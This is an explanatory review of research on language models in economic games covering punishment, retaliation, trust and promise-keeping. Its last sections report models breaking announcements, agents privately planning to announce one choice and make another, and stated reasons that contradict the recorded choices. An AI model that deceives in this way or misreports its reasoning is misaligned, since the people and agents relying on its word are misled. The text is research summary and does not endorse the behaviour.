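In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer, and the ratio is the number of punishments for each reward. The last column estimates *p*, the number of punishment tokens each agent spends per round, from the published payoffs and contributions. Under the rules, the average payoff should equal 40 + 0.6*c* − 4*p*, where *c* is the mean contribution.

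| Players | Mean contribution | Free riding | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
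| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

People punished about five times for every three rewards, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. The four non-reasoning models contributed more than most of the reasoning models and never free rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the better models cooperate as much as people do but in a different way, and they doubt whether those models understand deterrence at all.

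The ratios are weaker evidence of reluctance to punish than they look. The four ordinary models had no free riders in their groups, so there was little for them to punish. The ratio also hides how much punishing took place. Llama's ratio is a tenth of o1-mini's, yet Llama's agents appear to have spent slightly more on punishment, because they handed out so many rewards. Only GPT-4o seems to have punished almost nobody. (The estimates would be too high if some reward tokens went to invalid recipients and disappeared.)

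Rewarding others in this game may not be much of a sacrifice either, since agents that reward each other get their tokens back. One o1-preview agent noted that it had received 12 reward tokens in one round and 19 in the next, and concluded that the others had begun to reciprocate. This is closer to exchanging favours than to giving up tokens for the good of the group.

Punishment sometimes backfired. An o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1 to encourage contributions and put in 10 tokens. Other members punished it so heavily that it reported a payoff of about −10.7. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and by round 6 it explained that free riding there was profitable and carried no penalty. The people in Gürerk's experiment instead moved towards the sanctioning group over time. In the single run with o3-mini at high effort, punishment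 reduced earnings so much that agents averaged 36.95 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the reasons that agents gave for their decisions. Among the four ordinary models, moral considerations appeared in 35% of the explanations for punishing and rewarding other agents, but in no more than 1% of those for choosing a group or deciding how much to contribute. We can't tell from these explanations whether moral judgements caused the choices.

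To check whether the results depended on the exact rules, the researchers reran the game with Llama and o1-mini under different settings. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its tokens in every variation, even when punishment cost three times as much or removed one token instead of three. This suggests that the threat of punishment was not what kept Llama contributing. Raising the multiplier to 2.5, which makes contributing less costly, led o1-mini to contribute even less, about 7% of its tokens. Recasting the game as a community project cut o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46%. The researchers ran each variation only once.

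The main experiment has other limits. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could take revenge on the one that had cheated it in an earlier round. But the same seven agents kept playing together, so a punisher could still gain if its fines raised everyone's later contributions. Only in the last round would punishers lack that motive. The researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort once each, and every other model five times. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

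The divide between reasoning and ordinary models looks less clear among newer models. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, including a public goods game, and told them to maximise their own points. Models released since 2025 nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it still free rode in about 80% of public goods games. The researchers suggest the divide has narrowed because developers now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

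### Punishment in groups of smaller models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested costly punishment without rewards. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds with the same endowment and the same return from the pool as Fehr and Gächter's students. After each round, agents could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the other members. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

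In comparable experiments with people, the option to punish raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. For Qwen agents of every model size, it lowered the final-round average, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Part of the reason may be that the Qwen agents' contributions had no decline for punishment to reverse. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the average contribution of each Qwen size rose slightly.

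Some of the models also punished high contributors more than low contributors. In groups of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent received about 0.6 more punishment points for each extra token it contributed, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, as most people do. People sometimes punish high contributors too, and one explanation is that free riders are retaliating against those who fined them. This does not fit the Qwen agents. An agent that felt something like resentment should have punished more after being punished, but the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it dealt out in the next (correlations between −0.13 and +0.12).

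These results are unstable, however. The 7-billion-parameter model punished high contributors over the whole game but low contributors in round 1. The strength of the link between contributions and punishment also changed substantially when Teo renamed the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction". Whenever the program could not parse an agent's answer, it recorded no punishment. The results suggest that small models do not use fines to discipline free riders, but they don't show what larger models would do.

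Punishment can leave human groups worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 360 versions of the game, played by 7,100 people, that varied features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first and larger set of versions, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, a much smaller gain than in the experiments Teo used for comparison. It also lowered groups' overall earnings by 11% on average, after subtracting the cost of punishing. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain, and the best predictor was whether players could communicate. A group of models that contributes heavily and rarely punishes, like the GPT-4o agents, may therefore earn more than many human groups that punish. But a free rider from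 outside could still exploit it, and the researchers did not add one to a cooperative group in either experiment with models.

### Defecting against a defector

There is much more evidence on retaliation between two players. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It behaved the same way when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, and when the payoffs were in dollars or coins instead of points.

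This is the most profitable way to play, though it also looks like a grudge. With the dollar payoffs from the earlier example, defecting for nine rounds against a partner who keeps cooperating earns $45 (nine times $5), while forgiving earns $27 (nine times $3). When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first. The first defection could not have been revenge, because the partner had not yet done anything, so in this version GPT-4 seems to have been calculating payoffs.

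Another version points the other way. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3. The payoffs had not changed, and the partner would have kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been an accident. A model with an analogue of anger that depends on blame would behave like this, but so would one that imitates people, or one that reasons that a partner who slipped by accident is worth keeping. (The section on guilt returns to apologies after a defection.)

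Later work shows that GPT-4's unforgiving play is not typical of language models. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), cited by Tewolde and colleagues, found that the earlier models they tested forgave more and retaliated less than people do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in a range of repeated games and measured how often each cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected.

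| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models retaliate almost every time, and GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Llama 3.3 was the most generous contributor in Guzman Piedrahita's groups, but here it rarely cooperated, and it did so slightly more often with partners who had just defected. A stable disposition should have produced more consistent behaviour across the two experiments.

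Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and likens their play to grim trigger. The percentages alone cannot establish this, because a player using tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also defects right after a defection. The two strategies differ only when the partner goes back to cooperating, a situation that Akata and colleagues built into their script. The estimates for the most capable models are also rough, because each model played every game only once against each scripted opponent.

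The final round, round 10, is a better test of motives because nobody can retaliate after it. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 56% of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Its earlier cooperation therefore seems to have depended on the threat of retaliation. That threat cannot explain the Claude models' cooperation in round 10.

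### Cooperation without costly punishment

Tewolde and colleagues then asked what would make models cooperate if they cared only about their own points. They added four arrangements to their one-shot dilemmas and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. Without any of the arrangements, the models achieved 7%.

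Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised this to 59%. When agents instead met a new partner every round and could see what that partner had done in the previous three rounds, it rose to only 32%. It rose to 23% when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

When a partner had defected in its last round, the agents defected 80 to 100% of the time. That resembles punishment on behalf of someone else, because the partner's victim was another player, but defecting against such a partner does not lower the agent's own payoff in that round. It can lower later payoffs, because a future partner who sees only the defection cannot tell that it was deserved. The models did worse with the longer record, even though it should solve that problem. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

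The other two arrangements worked better. Agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating for everyone if all of them delegate and defecting otherwise, which achieved 70% of the gain. They could also sign contracts that attach payments to actions, which achieved 80%. Suppose that in their Prisoner's Dilemma a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. The contract is a commitment device in the sense introduced earlier, because it lowers the payoff from defecting without anyone having to be angry enough to punish it.

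None of the four arrangements let an agent pay to reduce another's points, so the experiment did not test costly punishment. The agents' written reasons mostly concerned their own payoff and the other players' likely strategies, and almost never mentioned a dislike of unequal outcomes. This was partly because the instructions asked for such reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always defected in these one-shot games, cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where the prompts gave the rules and history, then asked for a choice.

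## Do they repay trust when nothing forces them to?

A player who retaliates against a defector, or cooperates to keep a partner cooperating, may only be protecting future earnings. A trustee in a one-shot trust game has no future earnings to protect, so the amount returned is the clearest measure of trustworthiness in these games. Researchers report that amount in different ways.

### How much does a trustee have to return?

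Suppose the trustor starts with $10 and sends *x*. The trustee receives 3*x* and returns a share *r* of it. The trustor ends with

10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + *x*(3*r* − 1),

which is more than $10 only if *r* is above one third. If he sends $6, the trustee receives $18. A trustee who returns a quarter of that hands back $4.50 and leaves the trustor with $8.50, worse off than if he had kept his money. A trustee who returns half leaves him with $13.

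People return only slightly more than this threshold. The human benchmark in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) comes from a meta-analysis in which trustees returned 37.2% of the tripled amount on average. At that rate, a trustor gains about 12 cents on each dollar sent.

### What chatbots returned

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Google's Gemini) play a trust game in which both players start with 12 points. The trustor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters triple. In the one-shot game, the models returned 23% to 32% on average, while people returned 17%.

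These percentages are shares of everything the trustee holds, including the trustee's own 12 points, so the break-even share is below one-third and depends on the transfer. Every percentage here is below one-third, but that alone doesn't show that the trustor lost points.

| Points sent | Points the trustee then holds | Share of holdings that repays the trustor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 36 | 22.2% |
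| 12 | 48 | 25.0% |

People and models both sent about half their points. If the trustor sent 6, the trustee would hold 30 points after the transfer was tripled, and would have to return 20% of them for the trustor to break even. People returned 17%, or about 5 points, slightly less than the trustor gave up. Claude returned 23%, or about 7 points, and ChatGPT-4 returned 32%, or nearly 10. These amounts are roughly 28%, 38% and 53% of the tripled transfer. The point figures are rough because they are calculated from averages, but they suggest that the typical trustor lost a little with people and gained with all three chatbots.

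These results may be weak evidence of how trustworthy the chatbots are. The researchers typed their prompts into the chatbots' public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Each one-shot prompt asked a model to play against itself 30 times, so the same model chose both the transfer and the repayment. That is closer to writing out plausible results for an experiment than to deciding what to do with someone else's money. The human data came from 82 women in a study of testosterone, which is a narrow comparison group.

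The models behaved less like people when the same pair played six rounds. People returned 34% in the first round, double their one-shot rate, which makes sense because a generous return can encourage the next transfer. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, while Bard and Claude returned between 17% and 21%. If the trustor sends 6 points and the trustee returns half of the 30 points it then holds, the trustor ends the round with 21 points and the trustee with 15. Returning 12 points would have made their payoffs equal. ChatGPT-4's behavior looks more like a simple rule of returning half than a comparison of the two players' payoffs.

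People also responded to what their partner had just done. When a trustee's return rose by 10 percentage points, the human trustor sent about 14 points more in the next round, and when a trustor sent 10 points more, the human trustee returned about 3 points more. The models mostly didn't respond to their partner's choices, and the responses they did show were inconsistent. Claude sent slightly less after a better return. Bard returned a little more to trustors who sent more, but it returned less to them when a die roll could end the game early. Something like gratitude or resentment should have produced a steadier response.

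Personas had the largest effect. Ou and colleagues sorted the human players by how much they had given away in a separate dictator game. In the one-shot trust game, the stingiest 30% returned 18% and the most generous 30% returned 20%. Models told to be selfish returned between 0% (Claude) and 17% (Bard), and models told to be unselfish returned 37% to 50%. The gap between selfish and unselfish players was therefore much larger among the models than among the humans, as one would expect if the models were playing a role based on the word in the prompt.

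Persona and setting can also make the trustee much steadier. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 characters with names, jobs and backgrounds, and had 16 pairs play a repeated trust game. In 14 of the 16, the trustee usually returned more than the trustor had sent, and the returned share stayed stable from round to round, as it does in most human pairs.

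### What newer models expect of a trustee

Yan and colleagues tested 20 models, but mainly asked them to predict what a trustee would do. Their prompt showed five past transactions and asked what share the next trustee would return. The researchers used the answer to generate five new transactions, showed those to the model, and repeated this 30 times. The starting numbers gradually stop affecting the answers, which come to reflect the model's own expectation.

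GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. A model that predicts low returns would not necessarily return little itself.

GPT-4.1 also played the trustee, after seeing a single earlier transaction. Its expectations predicted its returns well (a correlation of 0.82), but a calculation that started with no expectations and used only that transaction predicted them almost as well (0.79). This suggests that GPT-4.1 mostly followed the example it had seen. Examples influence people too. In Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's experiment, trustors got more back when the players had read how an earlier group behaved.

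GPT-4.1's forecasts also depended on how the trustor was described. It predicted that a trustee would return 18% of the tripled amount to a trustor described as neither warm nor competent, and 45% to one described as both. Competence alone added less than 2 points, and warmth alone added 16. An obligation to repay should not depend on the trustor's personality, so GPT-4.1 seems to predict that people repay trustors they like. That is different from honouring an obligation and from guilt aversion, which a later section covers.

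### Is the trustor trusting or just generous?

To separate the two motives, Xie and colleagues compared the ordinary trust game with a version that still tripled the transfer but did not allow the trustee to send anything back.

People sent $6.00 on average when a return was possible and $3.60 when it was not. GPT-4, playing 53 different characters, sent $6.90 and $6.30. Its difference is a quarter the size of the human one and only just statistically significant. Taken at face value, the prospect of repayment accounts for about 40% of what people sent and about 9% of what GPT-4 sent. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do, but the results fit better with a generous player who gives a little more when a return is possible.

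Models from different companies now differ widely in how much they trust. Affonso also had the 25 models play three trust games and scored each model's trust from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Anthropic's models averaged 0.57, Google's 0.44 and OpenAI's 0.40. Llama 3.3 scored 0.59 but rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so trusting in one game does not guarantee cooperation in another. Scores for the most capable models are as rough as their cooperation rates. The paper does not report how much each model returned as trustee.

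### When trust collapsed

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, put models in the trustor's place for ten rounds against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. They prompted the model to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk, and each round they gave it the number of rounds left and the average return so far.

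The table shows the models' earnings as a percentage of the most a trustor could have earned by knowing the program's behaviour in advance. Over ten rounds, that maximum is $100 if the program returns nothing, $150 if it returns half and $300 if it returns everything.

| Trustor | Maximise profit: returns 0% | Returns 50% | Returns 100% | Seek risk: returns 0% | Returns 50% | Returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
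| DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 90 | 75 | 57 | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 83 | 70 | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| o1-mini | 100 | 67 | 33 | 13 | 98 | 97 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 67 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A trustor who never sends anything finishes with $100, which is 67% of $150 and 33% of $300. o1-mini earned that amount when told to maximise profit, so it sent practically nothing, even to a partner who would have tripled its money every round. Its play could not reveal that partner's generosity, because a trustee who receives nothing has nothing to return. DeepSeek-R1 typically tried larger amounts early on and adjusted to what came back.

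Li and colleagues explain the difference using the reasoning the models wrote out. In one excerpt, o1-mini described the game as one-shot, although up to nine more rounds would follow the first, and concluded that the trustee would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same textbook conclusion, then raised the possibility of testing the partner with a small transfer in the first few rounds. The researchers attribute this step to planning ahead and thinking about the other player's mind, and they argue that the OpenAI models confused maximising profit with maximising immediate profit.

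This explanation attributes the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini to the content of their reasoning, since both are reasoning models. GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, did nearly as well as DeepSeek-R1, and asking it to think step by step made no detectable difference. The excerpts illustrate the explanation but cannot confirm it.

The risk-seeking results suggest a simpler explanation, that o3-mini was following a phrase in its instructions and paying little attention to its partner. When told to be risk-seeking, it earned nothing from the program that returned 0%, so it must have sent its full $10 in every round, even though the prompt kept reporting that nothing had come back. With a different phrase in the instructions, the same model had sent almost nothing to a generous partner. Its trust did not collapse in general, since when told to be helpful it earned 98% of the maximum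 from the program that returned half.

### Do the stakes matter?

The budget named in the prompt has some effect on what share of it models send. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) gave trustors budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Gemini 2.0 invested 58% of the smallest budget, 42% of the middle one and 33% of the largest. GPT-4o went from 79% to 71%, and DeepSeek-V3 invested 75% of both the smallest and the largest. The study used only 36 prompts across the three budgets, so a few different answers could produce most of these changes.

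Buyl and colleagues also had two copies of a model chat with each other before the game to build trust. The chat made little difference to how much GPT-4o invested and lowered DeepSeek's investment at high stakes. Across the various ways of building trust, the trust models reported on a psychological questionnaire was either barely related to their behaviour or moved in the opposite direction. A model's statement that it trusts its partner is therefore poor evidence of how it will play.

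### Who is on the other side?

Xie and colleagues found that most of their models sent more to a partner described as human than to one described as an AI agent. They also gave GPT-4 a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a larger one. It took the chance 72% of the time when the outcome depended on another person's trustworthiness, and 21% of the time when it was a plain gamble. Humans took it 54% and 29% of the time, respectively.

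In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) showed that training text can give a model the opposite bias. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about the users of AI assistants. One set of texts described users who mostly wanted to help others, and a second set described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. Both kinds of copy then played the trustor with $10, after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had either repaid generously or kept nearly everything. In some games, a random device with the same record decided the return, and the rest of the money still went to the other player.

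| Who decides the return, and the record | Sent after reading about helpful users | Sent after reading about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user, generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The bottom two rows are hard to explain by payoff calculation, since the person and the device had the same record. The copies trained on exploitative users treated a bad record as a reason to stop trusting a person but not a device, much as Sanfey's participants rejected low offers more often from people than from a computer. The similarity is limited, though, because sending $7.20 to a device that has returned almost nothing is a bad bet. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the copies trained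 on exploitative users again sent more to the device than to the person ($3.50 against $1.50), but the copies trained on helpful users sent the device even more.

The models' forecasts did not explain the distrust either. Both kinds of copy predicted that an AI-assistant user with a generous record would return about $15 on a transfer of $10, but one kind then sent $8.60 and the other $3.70.

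## Do they keep a promise when breaking it pays?

A trustee who sends money back is responding to something the trustor has already done, while a promise creates an obligation through words alone. Promises in these games are not binding, so a player who cares only about money can ignore them. People often keep them anyway, perhaps because breaking them would make them feel guilty (discussed in a later section).

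Two 2026 papers from the same research group tested whether language models keep a promise when breaking it would earn them more. In the first, the experimenters wrote the model's announcement, while in the second, the models wrote their own. The first has cleaner results, but a model that departs from an announcement someone else wrote has hardly broken a promise.

### What breaking an announcement pays

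*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier experiment, from April. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that don't directly affect payoffs and bind no one. The prompt described a game for three, four or five players, listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and requested the model's actual choice with a brief reason. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt, and each game was played once. The researchers asked nine models each question five times and used the most common answer.

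They measured the temptation to break an announcement as

gain = (best payoff available if the others keep their word) − (payoff from keeping one's own word).

Suppose three players have 5 tokens each in a public goods game, and all three announce that they will contribute everything. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If everyone keeps the promise, the pool of 15 becomes 22.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one player contributes nothing, the pool of 10 becomes 15 and each player gets 5. The promise-breaker also has the 5 tokens they kept, for a total of 10. The promise-breaker therefore gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5.

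The other five games tempt players in different ways.

| Game | What a player chooses | What the player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0 to 5 tokens to contribute | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap dish (worth $5, price $2) or an expensive one (worth $10, price $8) | The dish's worth, minus an equal share of the whole bill |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 0 to 5 fish to catch | The catch, or nothing for anyone if the total exceeds three fish per player |
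| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the group's lowest effort − 2 × own effort |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | $0 for volunteering; for not volunteering, $1 if someone else does and −$5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar or stay home | $10 for going if fewer than half go, −$5 for going otherwise, $0 for staying |

### How often nine models broke their announcements

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements, and the number of players made almost no difference. In the table, the columns for single games show results for three players, and the last column shows how many of the reasons for breaking an announcement never mentioned the announcement.

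| Model | Broken, all games | Broken, public goods | Broken, Weakest Link | Reason never mentions the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 83% | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 41% | 53% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 42% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 50% | 78% | 81% |
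| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 36% | 64% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 3% | 59% |

These rates need to be compared with that of a player who ignores its own announcement. Because the experiment used every possible announcement equally often, such a player contradicts its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six, or 83%, in the three games with six options. The average over the six games is 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5 mini's rate. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 are within three points of it. The announcement seems to have had almost no influence on these three models' choices, which is different from a tendency to deceive. The other six models fell at least seven points below the baseline, so their announcements had some influence on what they did.

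The rates also don't show whether a model broke its word in its own favor or in the other players' favor. In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both broke 50% of their announcements. GPT-5 did so by always ordering the expensive dish, and DeepSeek by always ordering the cheap one, which is worse for the player who orders it and better for the others.

### Does it matter whether the others get hurt?

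Some broken announcements harm nobody. Suppose three players share a lake that can support a catch of up to 9 fish. One announces a catch of 2, and the others announce 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the first player takes 1 fish instead, it breaks its word, but it earns 1 and saves the others' catch.

Shi and colleagues separated profitable ways of breaking a promise that left the group no worse off from those that hurt it. Models took a harmless option 72.9% of the time when one was available, and a harmful option 38.4% of the time when one was available. The researchers conclude that most models are more willing to break their word when doing so doesn't hurt others.

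Part of this gap comes from the games themselves. Suppose a player in the Weakest Link has announced an effort of 5, and the lowest effort anyone else has announced is 3. Keeping the promise earns 3 × 3 − 2 × 5 = −1. Dropping to 2 earns 2 and lowers the group's minimum effort, so it counts as a harmful opportunity. But dropping to 3 earns 3 and hurts no one. A player who cared only about money would choose 3, and the method would record that the player declined a harmful opportunity.

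The public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma are better tests, because every profitable broken promise in them hurts the group. In three-player games, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B broke their promise every time it was profitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so two thirds of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and about half the time in public goods.

A few models seem more restrained when breaking a promise would hurt others. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 all broke fewer announcements in public goods than in the Weakest Link, where the most profitable deviation is always harmless, and the difference held in every group size. Qwen3-30B never broke a public goods announcement, but it also kept nearly all its Weakest Link announcements, including many where breaking them would have raised the whole group's earnings. A player who kept its word out of concern for others would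 have treated the two games differently, so Qwen3-30B may just have repeated the number in the prompt.

### What the models wrote about it

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons given for all 20,428 individual answers that broke an announcement and rate how far each acknowledged the change. By its ratings, about 50% did not mention the announcement, 4% mentioned it only as a fact, 30% acknowledged the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering", and 16% called it something like a broken promise or reasoned about it strategically.

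Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem for most of the models is unreflective payoff-seeking, and that deliberate deception plays a smaller part. The counts support a weaker claim. Reasons that failed to acknowledge any change were the majority for only four of the nine models, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano account for nearly half of the reasons that never mention the announcement.

The ratings are also a poor measure of awareness. The prompt called for brief reasoning, and a short answer about how many fish to catch can easily leave out a promise that the model had registered. Some companies filter their models' reasoning before users see it.

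In two of the published examples, the stated reasons did not match what the models did. Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish, then wrote that catching more would violate its promise and that 0 was therefore the best choice, but its recorded choice was 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced 0 "to encourage others to catch more", although the experimenters had written that announcement.

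### Assigned announcements and instructions to win

The second example points to the experiment's main weakness. People who read "you publicly announced 5 tokens" when they had announced nothing would probably not feel bound by it. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned announcement would probably break its own too. This doesn't follow for a player motivated by guilt, because guilt depends on having led someone to expect something.

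The prompt also included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that follows this instruction has to break its announcement whenever doing so pays more. The broken announcements are therefore evidence that the models put an explicit instruction ahead of an implicit norm, and weaker evidence of what they would do without a stated goal. We also can't tell whether 56.6% is high without data from people playing the same games under the same instructions.

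### Promises the models made themselves

The sequel, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), used the same six games but had five agents play each other for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. They carried these ratings into the next round. The researchers ran each group 20 times.

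The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke over the ten rounds when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
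| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the Weakest Link and broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. But the Weakest Link hardly tested its honesty, because once everyone has promised full effort, even a purely selfish player keeps the promise. The Claude agents all chose an effort of 5 in every round and earned 5 each, and an agent that dropped to 4 would have earned only 4.

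The Volunteer's Dilemma does tempt players to break their word, because anyone who expects somebody else to volunteer can earn $1 more by not volunteering. In the first round, 60% of the Claude agents announced that they would volunteer and then didn't. No Claude agent volunteered in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost $5. Among the Llama agents, 98% broke their announcements.

The first round is the closest match to the one-shot experiment because no agent had yet seen how the others behaved. Averaged over the six games, GPT-5.2 broke 64% of its announcements in that round, Claude 66% and Llama 81%. These models therefore kept their own promises no better than the earlier models had kept assigned ones, which supports Shi and colleagues' guess. The comparison is rough, however, because the models were different and many of the assigned announcements were easy to keep, whereas an agent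 that writes its own can choose one that sounds cooperative.

### Learning to tell the truth

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents broke 100% of their announcements in round 1, 6% in round 2, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2's agents broke between 90% and 100% in every round.

Claude's agents broke fewer promises because they stopped announcing the cheap dish, not because they started ordering it. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns $3. If all order the expensive one, each earns $2. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner earns $6.80 and the others earn $1.80. Both models' agents earned $2 on average in every round, apart from a one-cent difference in one round, so they ordered the expensive dish practically every time.

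In the public goods game, Claude agents came to keep most of their promises and to contribute more. A group that contributes an average of *c* tokens per agent earns 5 + 0.5*c* each, so contributions can be calculated from the payoffs. In the first round the Claude agents broke every announcement and contributed nothing. In the second round they again contributed nothing, but only 17% of their announcements were false. By round 10 their contributions had risen to about 2.1 tokens, and the share of broken announcements had fallen to 8%. GPT-5.2's announcements became just as accurate over the same rounds, but its contributions fell from about 1 token in round 2 to almost none. The published prompts don't state how many rounds there will be, so Claude may have contributed in the last round to keep the others contributing.

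The private plans show whether agents intended to break their announcements, which the April experiment could not. In more than 99% of the cases where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, the plan had already stated that the agent would announce one dish and order the other. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. It usually switched its choice after the others made their announcements.

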